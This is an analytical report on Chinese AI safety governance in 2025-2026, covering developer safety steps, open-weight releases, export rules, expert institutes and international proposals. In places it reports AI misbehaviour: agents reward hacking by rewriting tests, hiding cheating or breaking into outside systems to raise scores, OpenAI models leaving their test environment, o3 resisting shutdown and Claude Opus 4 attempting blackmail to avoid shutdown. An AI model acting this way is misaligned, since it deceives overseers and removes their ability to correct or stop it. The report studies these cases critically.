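Several of the developers blamed American chip restrictions, arguing that a laboratory short of computing power will test less thoroughly. The argument is partly right, since thorough tests of agents use a lot of computing power. But a laboratory with more chips might well use them to train a bigger model, and publishing a framework takes hardly any computing power. The three companies could even have adapted the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, with its yellow and red lines, though the hardest part would be promising to stop when a model crosses a red line.

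### Four safety steps in 2026

Companies took at least four more specific steps in the autumn of 2026.

The best documented case is Moonshot's. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement (9.5 of 57.5 points), and the new model is still far better at hacking than the previous one.

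Removing the material from training makes more sense for an open-weight model than teaching it to refuse, because someone who downloads the weights can undo refusals by retraining but has to get missing knowledge from elsewhere. But attack code is easy to find online, and much of hacking is ordinary programming skill that Moonshot would not want to remove. That skill probably accounts for the remaining 81%.

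Moonshot was not among the companies that signed the commitments in 2024 or joined them in 2025, and no known Chinese rule required it to filter its training data. Concern for its reputation is a better explanation for the filtering. An earlier model, Kimi K3, had got around the restrictions of a British government test in August, and foreign customers matter a great deal to Chinese developers. Graylin and colleagues found that text models earn little in China and that demand from abroad has become the main source of growth. Moonshot may also have wanted to get ahead of regulation, because officials had been discussing limits on advanced models since at least July. The filtering had a real but small drawback for the company, since a lower score makes a model look weaker next to its competitors.

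Zhipu took a different approach and released GLM-5.3 in stages, Concordia AI reported in September. In a staged release, a developer usually starts with a limited group of users or with access through its own servers, and opens the model further if nothing goes wrong. This is especially useful before publishing weights, because afterward the developer can no longer fix a problem for everyone. How much it helps depends on what the developer looks for between stages and whether a bad result would stop the next stage.

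Zhipu's most likely motive for caution was that it anticipated regulation. Its previous model, GLM-5.2, was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials had also consulted Zhipu, among other companies, about restricting foreign access to the best Chinese models, including unreleased ones. Zhipu might therefore have expected a careless release to bring stricter rules. It may also have been concerned about what the new model can do.

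Concordia AI noted in October that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. This step most resembles the commitments, since ByteDance's cloud company had promised a specialised team almost two years earlier. It is also the hardest to interpret, because a Chinese company's "safety" department could spend most of its time on banned posts and data leaks, and ByteDance has had to control content since the Party's backlash against its news apps in 2017. The department would be more significant if it could hold back a model that product teams wanted to launch. Regulation is the most natural explanation for the new department, since many of ByteDance's services need the authorities' approval.

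Concordia AI also reported in October that DeepSeek had described how it reduces "reward hacking" by agents. Developers train agents by giving them tasks and rewarding success, which is usually checked automatically. An agent may learn to pass the check without doing the task. For example, a coding agent might rewrite a test that its program fails. TC260's 2026 Framework describes a more dangerous version, in which models broke into outside systems to raise their scores.

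DeepSeek's commercial interests explain this work well. An agent that cheats in training will also cheat customers, who want working software, so DeepSeek would have to deal with the problem even if it did not care about safety. The work is therefore more likely to continue than a project that depends on government priorities. But commercial pressure is strongest against cheating that customers notice. If a developer penalises only the cheating it catches, the agent may learn to hide it better, and an agent that hides its conduct is much closer to the loss of control that TC260 fears.

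The four steps show somewhat more activity than the developers' remarks at WAIC would suggest. Existing regulation explains little of it apart from ByteDance's department, because the filing system does not test for hacking skill or reward hacking. Customers, competitors and the expectation of new rules seem to matter more. These pressures give a company enough reason to deal with dangers that embarrass it or spoil its product, but much less reason to look for rare and disastrous behaviour that nobody else is likely to find.

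### Why Chinese companies give their models away

A company that publishes a model's weights gives away something expensive to make, since anyone can then run the model without paying the company. Takshashila's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier open-weight model at around $200 million, and most American companies recover such costs by charging people to use their models.

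Graham Webster offers several explanations for why Chinese companies release open models in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*. Start-ups learned from DeepSeek's success that an open release attracts attention, which helps them find investors and staff. American chip controls also leave Chinese companies with too little computing power to serve many users while they train the next model, and an open release lets users run the model on their own chips. Alibaba may hope that people who build on its Qwen models will later rent its cloud servers. Cheap, capable open models also put pressure on the high prices of American competitors, and Beijing has no reason to object to that.

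The government also gains in other ways. Xi again supported open source in his Shanghai speech. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that openness helps China get around restrictions on computing power, broadens the market for its own AI chips and brings Chinese technical standards to developing countries. A ministry in Kenya or Indonesia can run a Chinese model on its own servers without sending its data to the United States or China.

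Some of these motives are more durable than others. Laboratory leaders told Graylin and colleagues that commercial considerations drove openness more than political ones, and described Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed as a business choice. A company that publishes weights to gain recognition may stop once it is well known. DeepSeek intends to stay open, but it is unusual in being partly state-owned now and having no conventional business model. Its openness depends on the state's patience as well as its own preferences.

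Open release also has advantages for safety. Outsiders can test an open model without special access, as CAICT did with 15 coding models. Researchers can study the model's internal workings, and a hospital can keep using the same tested version after the developer moves on to another.

### What a developer gives up

The main argument against publishing the weights of the most capable models is that nobody can undo the publication. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing advanced open-weight AI, notes that developers cannot recall released weights and that users can bypass the safeguards. If a closed model turns out to help with pathogens, its developer can block such requests the same day and search its records for the users who sent them. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version and ask people to switch, but dangerous users will not do so.

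GLM-5.2 shows why this has become more urgent. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation that put the model only a few months behind leading American models in ability but far behind in safety. Concordia AI's first monitoring report had found open and closed models about equally safe in 2025. The two findings cover different models and tests, so they do not prove that open models have become less safe. Equal scores would still overstate the relative safety of open models, because users can remove their safeguards.

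The size of the newest models offers some protection. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, roughly 50 times what a good home graphics card has. To run it, most criminals would have to rent servers, and the company that owns them might notice. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints, and rented computing power could be one of them. The protection is temporary because developers keep getting similar abilities out of smaller models. It would also do little against a foreign intelligence service, which has its own servers.

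Chinese official advice recognises the danger but offers few remedies, as Sheehan and Singer noted of TC260's 2025 Framework. A 2025 WAIC action plan proposed an "open source compliance system" and safety guidelines for open-source communities, according to Concordia AI, but named no agency to create them. Neither document specifies which test result should stop companies such as Zhipu or Moonshot from publishing a model.

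Closing the models would also have drawbacks for people outside China. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University brief, describes how widely the world has adopted Chinese open models and advises policymakers to study how people use them before acting. This is sound advice because the risks vary greatly with the use. A company that uses a small Qwen model to sort invoices gains little dangerous ability, but a ban on open release would hurt the company as much as it would hurt a hacker.

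### What officials considered in July

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had met AI companies to discuss restricting exports of advanced models. RANE adds that the restrictions might have covered both closed and open-weight models and required licences. Officials also discussed making it an offence under the National Security Law to steal or leak Chinese model technology, and limiting who may fund AI start-ups. The export restrictions would be similar to a US policy of the kind China regularly condemns. Less than a month earlier, the United States had blocked foreigners from using some of Anthropic's best models.

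Later that month, laboratory leaders at WAIC said they felt no government pressure to close their weights. Graylin and colleagues suggested three possible explanations for why this differed from the news. The laboratories might not yet have known about the plans, officials might have disagreed among themselves, or the planned restrictions might have been narrower than a general move away from open weights. What the government published in October fits the last explanation best, although officials may still have disagreed beforehand.

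### The export rules of October 2026

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's list of technologies that companies may export only with permission or not at all. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. The consultation closed on 15 November. The table combines the commerce ministry's explanation, as reported in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), with the bans described in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

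| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) | No control |
| Shares technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers | No control |
| Exports listed technology as open source | Simplified licence |
| Uses listed technology in its own computing centre abroad | Simplified licence |
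| Deploys a model with restricted technology on servers abroad | Control |
| Exports the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data | Ban |
| Exports the core technology of agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Ban |

The exceptions protect the industry's main interests. Companies earn money abroad largely through online access, which remains unrestricted. The simplified licence for their own foreign computing centres matters because, as Graylin and colleagues report, frontier training still relies largely on advanced American-designed chips that Chinese laboratories use through partners outside China. A strict rule against taking training methods abroad could have stopped China's own developers from training their best models.

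The ministry gave safety as one of its reasons. It said it wants AI to be safe and controllable, and warned that people could use it to generate and alter malicious code and attack critical infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). It also mentioned preventing the risk of "losing control over technologies". Because this phrase appears next to a warning about improper proliferation, it probably refers to technology getting into the wrong hands. It is not evidence that the commerce ministry worries about models that disobey their developers.

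The exceptions also suggest that misuse was not the drafters' main concern. A foreign criminal can ask for malicious code through an API just as easily as from a downloaded model. Online access is less dangerous than releasing the weights because a company can monitor its API and cut off a user, but the draft, as the ministry described it, does not require companies to monitor. The ban on exporting models trained on sensitive national data would not prevent misuse either, since such a model could be harmless to everyone except the Chinese state. The list looks mostly like an attempt to keep valuable know-how and secrets in China, with some benefits for safety.

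From 16 October, before the list was final, companies had to register certain transfers of technology abroad. Six days later Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called this state approval, which may make it sound more dramatic than it was. Foreigners had been using both companies' models for years, as *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out for DeepSeek. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian told companies to carry on with their commercial work "as usual".

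MiniMax's registration covers both open publication and foreign licensing of some recent models and some it has yet to release, according to *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. The founder of an AI start-up told the agency that small companies used to have to guess what was legal and often held back from business abroad. A clear procedure may be better for them than none. It is too early to tell whether a small company will complete registration as quickly as DeepSeek, whose success the government wants to advertise.

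In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is using the episode to show that it can shut off the flow of open models, but is not doing so. This is right about new models. Beijing can do little about the old ones, and the exception for public technology reflects that. The exception could even give a company a reason to publish early if it expects stricter rules later.

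For open weights, export registration may matter more than the list. The filing rules exempt companies that only publish weights, so registration seems to be the first time the state checks many of these models before publication. Officials now appear to check whether the release gives away restricted technology. They could also check whether the model helps an amateur write attack code or make a pathogen, and how easily a user can remove its safeguards.

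Such questions would move China towards the approach in *Beyond the Binary*, which proposes tiers of release rather than a simple choice between open and closed. A model would be opened only when there is credible evidence that people can manage its risks. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may introduce its own "tiered governance" (fenji guanli, 分级管理) for open-weight models. Small models could then remain free for anyone to download, while a model as good at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro would first have to pass a test with its safeguards removed. But Moonshot published that model's weights on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft came out, so any such rule could apply only to the model's successors.

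## What scientists and state-linked institutes contribute

Chinese companies have little commercial or legal reason to look for rare and disastrous behaviour in their models. Much of the pressure to do so comes from scientists, policy scholars and institutes close to the state. They have helped bring the danger of losing control of AI into official texts, but they disagree about how urgent it is, and none of them can stop a company from training or releasing a model.

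### How experts reach officials

Chinese intellectuals suggest ideas and frame problems before officials write any rules, so not all policy comes from Xi Jinping, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a post on three prominent researchers. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as the main channel through which technical knowledge and foreign ideas reach Party leaders.

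Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing has used several of these channels. He is an outside adviser to the State Council, and he chaired the science ministry committee that called in 2021 for AI to always remain under human control. In 2024 he co-wrote an article in *Science* that warned of an "irreversible loss of human control" over autonomous systems. Xi used the principle of human control in a speech in Shanghai five years after Xue's committee did. A principle from an expert committee can therefore become part of the leader's own language, but many others had repeated this one by then, so the speech does not prove that Xue persuaded anyone.

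Experts have had clearer success with the details of policy than with larger questions. Scholars helped soften the 2023 draft rules on generative AI, but three years of their drafts for an AI law have not yet produced one. Geopolitechs notes that many academic debates about AI governance seem to have had little influence on policy.

### CnAISDA, a network without a laboratory

In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. Some Chinese experts soon wanted a counterpart, and several welcomed the idea on a panel in Beijing in June 2024. Over the following months, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai founded institutes and claimed on their websites to represent China. One contender was Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has briefed the UN Security Council on AI. That September he showed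 a UN audience a slide with a name close to the one the winners later adopted.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. It brings together existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT, and CCID, another research centre under MIIT. Unlike the others, CCID had done little international work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or speak for industrial development among members who care more about safety.

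A network had a political advantage, since the government did not have to choose between the rivals, and it was also cheap. When Singer and colleagues studied CnAISDA in June 2025, it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its listed telephone number and address were at Tsinghua. Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Canada, France and India had also chosen networks, so choosing one doesn't by itself show that China was less serious than other countries.

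CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would test models at home, although several members already did so separately. They concluded that the government had probably backed it mostly to gain a place in international discussions. The name slightly supports this reading, since "safety" comes before "development" in English but after it in Chinese, and the Chinese name calls the body a "network" rather than an "association".

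The members' concern about catastrophe still seems real. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, told WAIC in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now heads a security research centre at Tsinghua, became CnAISDA's public champion. She has asked the great powers to keep work on catastrophic risks separate from their rivalry. She also defended China's open models against Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who fears that criminals could misuse them. She conceded that they may be easier to misuse, but argued that outsiders can find their faults more easily.

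In its launch document, CnAISDA calls for scientific agreement on red lines for AI. The English version also calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls for warnings about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. The difference is small, but a threshold would commit someone to measuring a model and deciding when it had become too dangerous.

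### What has changed since June 2025

In July 2025 CnAISDA organised the first plenary session on safety in WAIC's history. Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the NDRC, told the audience that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, no official had publicly confirmed this before. Singer and colleagues had guessed a month earlier that the NDRC might be the sponsor, and Huo's appearance makes that more plausible. If the NDRC is the sponsor, the fact that its main job is promoting growth would help explain why CnAISDA has no power over developers.

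There is still no public sign that CnAISDA itself tests models, but its members have gained influence within China. In early 2026 TC260 created a working group on AI safety standards. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs it, and its vice-chairs come from CAICT, CNCERT, a police research institute and a state centre that evaluates information security. At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026).

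This roughly matches Singer and colleagues' prediction that CnAISDA would matter mainly by raising its members' standing. A chair at TC260 can do more to shape Chinese products than a delegate at a foreign summit. But the priorities TC260 published four days later included agents, guardrails, companion services and the grading of applications, which are closer to regulators' existing concerns than to AI escaping human control. Zhou's request will matter if the group writes a standard for testing deception or self-replication.

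### What Zheng Nanning's briefing proves

Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, is the clearest case of an expert with access to China's top leaders. He lectured to the Politburo in April 2025. In his July keynote at WAIC, he warned about AI that controls its own training and devoted one slide to safety. He said AI was already showing an ability to improve itself, and that countries and companies that rush to deploy it may gain a temporary advantage but will probably weaken human oversight.

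Zheng publicly expressed worry about losing control of AI within three months of speaking to the leaders in April, but that does not prove he raised the concern with them. He had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before, and he could have formed his view between the two talks. Xi's remarks may even have influenced him, since a senior academic could raise the subject more safely once Xi had spoken of "unprecedented risks and challenges".

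A month after Zheng warned against hasty deployment, the State Council published the AI Plus Opinions, which set high targets for adoption. If he also gave policymakers that warning as advice, they clearly did not follow it.

Like Zheng, two other Politburo lecturers, Gao Wen (2018) and Yu Xiaohui (January 2026), have warned publicly about severe risks. China's leaders have therefore heard from several people who take such risks seriously, but probably did not choose them for that reason, since all three were also eminent and had official connections.

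Singer and colleagues saw Xi's speech at the April session as a sign that the CnAISDA group might be influencing the leadership. This is possible, but Zheng is not one of the four people they describe as building the network. The session is better evidence that concern had spread among senior scientists than that one group had persuaded the leadership.

### The scientists who want red lines and emergency stops

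Yao, Xue and Fu, who are among China's best-known AI figures, signed a much stronger warning in the days before Zheng's keynote. This "Shanghai Consensus" came out of a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, the fourth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that began in 2023. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, also signed it.

Earlier statements from these meetings mostly described the danger as a future one. This time the signatories wrote that some current systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' attempts to control them. They asked developers for evidence of safety, and called for verifiable global red lines on AI behaviour and more research on AI that is safe by design.

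Because the same people sign many such statements, a new one is weak evidence of what other Chinese scientists think. The signature of Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up StepFun, is more informative, since his company would have to pay for the safeguards. CAICT later cited the Consensus in a report for industry, so the statement reached people who write standards. But the signatories spoke for themselves and could not commit a company or a ministry to anything.

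Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further into what should happen in an emergency. Their report, a plan for governing AI safety worldwide, came out in November 2025 at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project, and about 40 experts contributed. They warned that AI could threaten "even human survival", and proposed a system centred on the United Nations with three main parts:

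- Countries would agree on which risks could become uncontrollable, and jointly restrict the use of AI in sensitive work on missiles and on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.
- They would share tools and platforms for testing models, and warn each other across borders.
- If they identified a catastrophic risk, they would follow emergency protocols that could include suspending dangerous experiments and halting the deployment of a model.

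The argument for a global system is that a dangerous model can cause harm far from the country that made it, but only a few countries now test frontier models together. A government that learned of a problem from the news might be too late to protect its banks or power grid. Officials also need to agree in advance on who may order an emergency stop, because they will lose time if they have to negotiate this during an emergency.

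One objection to an emergency protocol is that the United Nations has no inspectors in AI laboratories and cannot order a company to stop. The protocol would work only if the company's home country wanted to use it, and that country might have the most to lose. Zhou Hui's proposal to let the State Council suspend high-risk AI would solve part of this problem inside China, but it would not help if China and the United States disagreed about the danger.

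Zeng and colleagues also cited a rise in recorded AI incidents, from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from an OECD database built from news reports, so part of the rise reflects greater press attention. Most of the incidents concerned issues such as digital security, privacy and transparency. The figures therefore support better regulation of AI in general, but they are poor evidence that AI is about to escape human control.

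The report's connection to the CAC gives it a good chance of reaching China's main AI regulator. Still, Concordia AI found that official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety, so the politicians there gave the subject much less attention than the experts did.

### CAICT's case for putting loss of control lower down

CAICT published a more cautious view on 24 November 2025, the same month as the World Internet Conference report. Two CAICT researchers are listed as contributors to the conference report, so the disagreement exists within institutes as well as between them.

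CAICT proposed ranking risks by how much harm they could do, how likely they are and how mature the technology is. Severe harms that current systems already cause come first. Data leaks from chatbots in some industries are a medium priority because they are common but less damaging. CAICT gave self-aware AI and a loss of control over AGI medium to low priority because, although the harm would be extreme, it thought they were unlikely in the near term and the technology was immature. Applications still at the proof-of-concept stage could rank lowest.

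This is a reasonable way for an institute with limited staff to plan its work. A hospital needs protection from data leaks this year, and engineers can hardly test a safeguard for a system that nobody has built. CAICT still asked for long-term monitoring and technical preparation for the danger.

The main weakness of CAICT's ranking is that a small chance of an enormous harm can outweigh a common but minor one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 data leaks a year cost 10 million yuan each, and that a loss of control would cost 100 trillion yuan and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year. The leaks would cost 1 billion yuan a year, while the expected cost of losing control would be 10 billion. CAICT could reply that nobody knows the real chance. If it were 1 in 10 million, the expected cost would fall to 10 million yuan a year, far less than the cost of the leaks. A ranking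 like CAICT's therefore depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure.

Waiting is also risky if the danger could arrive quickly. Zheng worried that AI in charge of its own training would develop faster. If it did, a crisis might follow the first clear warning before TC260 had time to write a standard.

Part of the dispute is over what "loss of control" means. CAICT had grouped it with self-awareness, citing as an example AI agents that talked to each other in a non-human language. Programs can switch to a more efficient code without being conscious, so this is weak evidence for the risk. Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, CISS, found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing. Its *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) distinguishes between a system that stops following rules or human wishes and one that people can no longer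 operate and manage. The OpenAI models that left their test environment in July 2026 fit the first description. An AI that nobody could switch off would fit the second, which is closer to what CAICT considered unlikely.

In later work, CAICT put more weight on the first kind. In its January 2026 report, it cited an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 trials, and a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to use blackmail to avoid being shut down 84% of the time. Researchers had designed both situations to provoke such behaviour, so the figures do not show how often it would occur in ordinary use. CAICT still placed AI that surpasses human intelligence, and is perhaps self-aware, in the distant future.

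In February 2026 CAICT added frontier risks to its safety benchmark. This was partly a return to an earlier interest. According to ChinAI, CAICT's first benchmark, in April 2024, had covered an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity". The addition is compatible with a medium-to-low priority, because CAICT had recommended monitoring. But the OpenAI break-in makes it harder to defend a low ranking based on the claim that nothing of the kind will happen soon.

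### Scholars who distrust the nuclear comparison

Other Chinese scholars dispute the way people describe the risk more than the risk itself. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, an article on the "trap" of comparing AI to nuclear technology, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue that people who make this comparison stress what the two technologies have in common and ignore how differently they work and affect the world. They also argue that it is a mistake to treat China and the United States like the two superpowers of the Cold War, because this leaves out everyone else.

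The first criticism matters for any plan based on nuclear arms control. Inspectors can count warheads and monitor uranium enrichment plants, but anyone can copy a model's weights in a few hours, and companies rather than armies build most models. The second criticism is also sound, because a deal between Washington and Beijing would not bind a developer in a third country.

However, neither point shows that a catastrophe is unlikely. Zeng and other scientists signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison was about priority, and they could accept it without believing that AI works like a bomb. Su and Jia themselves want global cooperation on AI safety, with methods that suit the technology.

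The harsher suspicion, that warnings of doom serve to hold China back, comes mainly from officials and state media. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that when American technology leaders asked for a slowdown in September 2026, Chinese state media called the idea a "Cold War playbook". The suspicion has some basis, because the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips and a joint slowdown would keep the leading country ahead.

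But a proposal can serve American interests and still respond to a real danger. Chinese scientists had been raising the risk since the late 2010s, long before the American calls for a slowdown, so the concern did not come only from abroad. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Fu's centre, rejects the use of AI governance for containment. Contrary to the state media, Xiao argues that the two countries need more expert dialogue about frontier risks and better communication after major incidents because they trust each other so little.

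Some sceptics make the milder claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from ordinary problems. CAICT's January report says attention worldwide is shifting from broad risks to those that hold back industry. This focus makes sense for a bank with an unreliable chatbot, and it is a mistake only if no one else works on the rare disasters.

Some international relations scholars want those disasters to get more attention. One at Tongji University in Shanghai argued in 2025 that China should treat existential risk from AI as a matter of national security. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, fears that terrorists could use models stripped of their safeguards to recreate dangerous organisms. Xiao points out that no binding treaty covers the problem and that the Biological Weapons Convention has no binding verification system.

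### What a broad consensus leaves out

In 2026, 16 organisations, including the Chinese Association for AI, drafted an AI governance initiative. They called for safety, fairness, balanced development, consensus, exchange between countries and benefits to people's livelihoods. At its release, Liang Zheng of Tsinghua said that governance was not keeping up with the technology. Cui Yong, also of Tsinghua, asked who is responsible for an agent's decisions and how to stop agents from committing telecom fraud, according to Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative*.

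Sixteen organisations can agree on fairness more easily than on when to halt a model. The initiative shows that governance is now a normal concern of Chinese scientific bodies, but it doesn't show how many of their members share Yao's fears or CAICT's calmer view.

The experts closest to the frontier debate have moved on to harder questions. At a forum Concordia AI held during WAIC in July 2026, Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan joined Bengio and others to discuss open weights and self-improving AI. A year earlier, Zheng had given self-improving AI a single slide.

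### The limits on dissent and money

Chinese experts can disagree openly about how likely a catastrophe is or whether the country needs an AI law, but they have much less freedom to blame the government. University presidents are generally Party officials, and universities align their research priorities with national aims. Singer and colleagues conclude that ideas about AI safety spread most easily when they complement national interests. A scientist can present a warning about superintelligence as a service to the state, but calling the adoption targets reckless would mean criticising a State Council policy.

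A researcher's silence about the dangers of the AI Plus plan is hard to interpret, because the researcher may see none or may prefer to raise them in private. Company employees are also important, since they may see a problem before any official does. A 2025 update to an expert draft of an AI law added protection for whistleblowers, according to Concordia AI, but the draft has no legal force.

Chinese research on frontier AI safety is growing. Concordia AI, which published its *State of AI Safety in China (2026)* in July 2026, counted 57 papers on the subject in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The number of papers is weak evidence of their quality, and AI research as a whole was also expanding quickly. In its 2024 survey, Concordia AI found strong Chinese work on making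 models robust but less on understanding how frontier models work internally, which is especially useful for detecting a model that hides its aims.

The research groups are mostly at universities. It is unclear how much money reaches independent researchers, and general donation figures don't help because they don't separate safety research from other causes. In its launch document, CnAISDA urged governments to spend more on AI safety, but there is still no reliable public figure for China's spending.

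## China's proposals abroad and its talks with the United States

China's government has published a series of plans for governing AI worldwide since October 2023. So far they have led mostly to training courses, technical standards and a new organisation in Shanghai. China also held its first formal talks on AI with the United States in May 2024 and resumed them in September 2026. The talks have produced an understanding about nuclear weapons and an agreement that the two countries will warn each other of serious AI incidents.

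### The plans of 2023 to 2025

China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, less than two weeks before Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit. China (2025) reprinted it, with three later proposals, in a submission to a United Nations commission on science and technology. In the clearest line on safety, China asked developers to make AI more predictable and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It also asked for tests based on levels of risk, joint efforts to keep terrorists and criminals from misusing AI, and a "prudent and responsible" attitude to military AI, especially from major countries. It did not define control or propose a way to check whether developers had maintained it.

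China wanted the United Nations to discuss a new international institution to govern AI. Three years later, no such institution exists, though the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance in August 2025. China had publicly backed both a month earlier, but governments had already agreed on them in the UN's Global Digital Compact in September 2024, so their creation is weak evidence of Chinese influence.

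The next two texts focused more on development. The Shanghai Declaration of July 2024 has a chapter on safety that begins with data security and privacy and does not mention loss of control. That September, China presented a plan to help developing countries build their own AI. It promised them ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, the only promise in the four texts with both a number and a deadline. The plan also called for common standards under the UN for assessing AI risks, which would take developing countries' interests into account.

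The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released at WAIC in July 2025, has 13 points, and safety is the tenth. China asked countries to assess risks in time, sort AI systems into tiers, test them, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. Xi had asked much the same of Chinese officials three months earlier. But the plan omits the 2023 line about human control and keeps only the older formula about safe and controllable AI. Premier Li Qiang spoke of human control at the conference the same day, so the omission probably wasn't a change of policy. It does suggest that the drafters did not see human control as the main message for other governments.

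The most useful safety idea is in the twelfth point, on aid, under which leading AI countries would help build platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments. If a Chinese institute had tested a model for its ability to write attack code, for example, Kenya could accept the result without training its own testers. But governments would first have to agree on what to test. Chinese tests for public chatbots check for banned political content, which few other countries would want to adopt as a standard, so recognition would have to be limited to risks such as cyberattacks and weapons. Eight months after the Action Plan, Zhou Bowen was still asking TC260's new working group to explore mutual recognition.

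China has made more progress on technical standards. It has led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Beijing Review's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), which cites the country's market regulator. Of these, 49 are for particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing. The other 29 are general and cover subjects including data governance and "security and trustworthiness". China has also worked with several countries on a guideline for the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and model poisoning. These risks are closer to the ones China's binding rules address than to the risk of a model escaping its developers' control.

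### Agents without borders

In July 2026, around the time of Xi's speech at WAIC, the CAC published an initiative on governing AI agents worldwide. It includes a section on "respecting diverse governance models", as Johanna Costigan notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. In other words, each government should be free to regulate agents in its own way.

That is harder to apply to agents than to chatbots. Suppose a Chinese agent books a hotel in Bangkok and, through a misunderstanding, cancels 200 other guests' reservations. Chinese rules apply to the company that runs the agent, and Thai rules apply to the hotel's computers. Respecting both systems does not determine who should stop the agent or compensate the guests. Samm Sacks heard speakers at WAIC ask whether agents from different countries could work together, and under which technical standards. An initiative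 is not binding, and China's domestic work on agents, which includes planned standards and a list of threats, is much further along.

Costigan also doubts that Beijing would apply its respect for diversity consistently. Taiwan, for example, is building a language model on its own government's data and its minorities' languages, partly to depend less on Chinese models, and Beijing seems very unlikely to support that.

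### WAICO's members and powers

The World AI Cooperation Organization is the largest result of China's AI diplomacy so far. Few details were available when Li proposed it in 2025, and Concordia AI still called them sparse late that year, after Xi had promoted the idea abroad. Ng and Chan (2026) report in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that a year after Li's proposal, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement with China. Asia Times (2026) counts 28 partners, mainly developing countries. The figures would agree if the 29 included China. China's legislature ratified the agreement in November.

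State media describe WAICO as a Shanghai-based intergovernmental organisation for promoting global AI governance, a purpose broad enough to include safety. TC260 wants governments to use it to align their rules and technical standards. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that foreign leaders at the founding hoped WAICO would help make AI secure as well as widely available. But it mentions no power to test a model, inspect a laboratory or order a company to stop, and it does not describe a safety programme.

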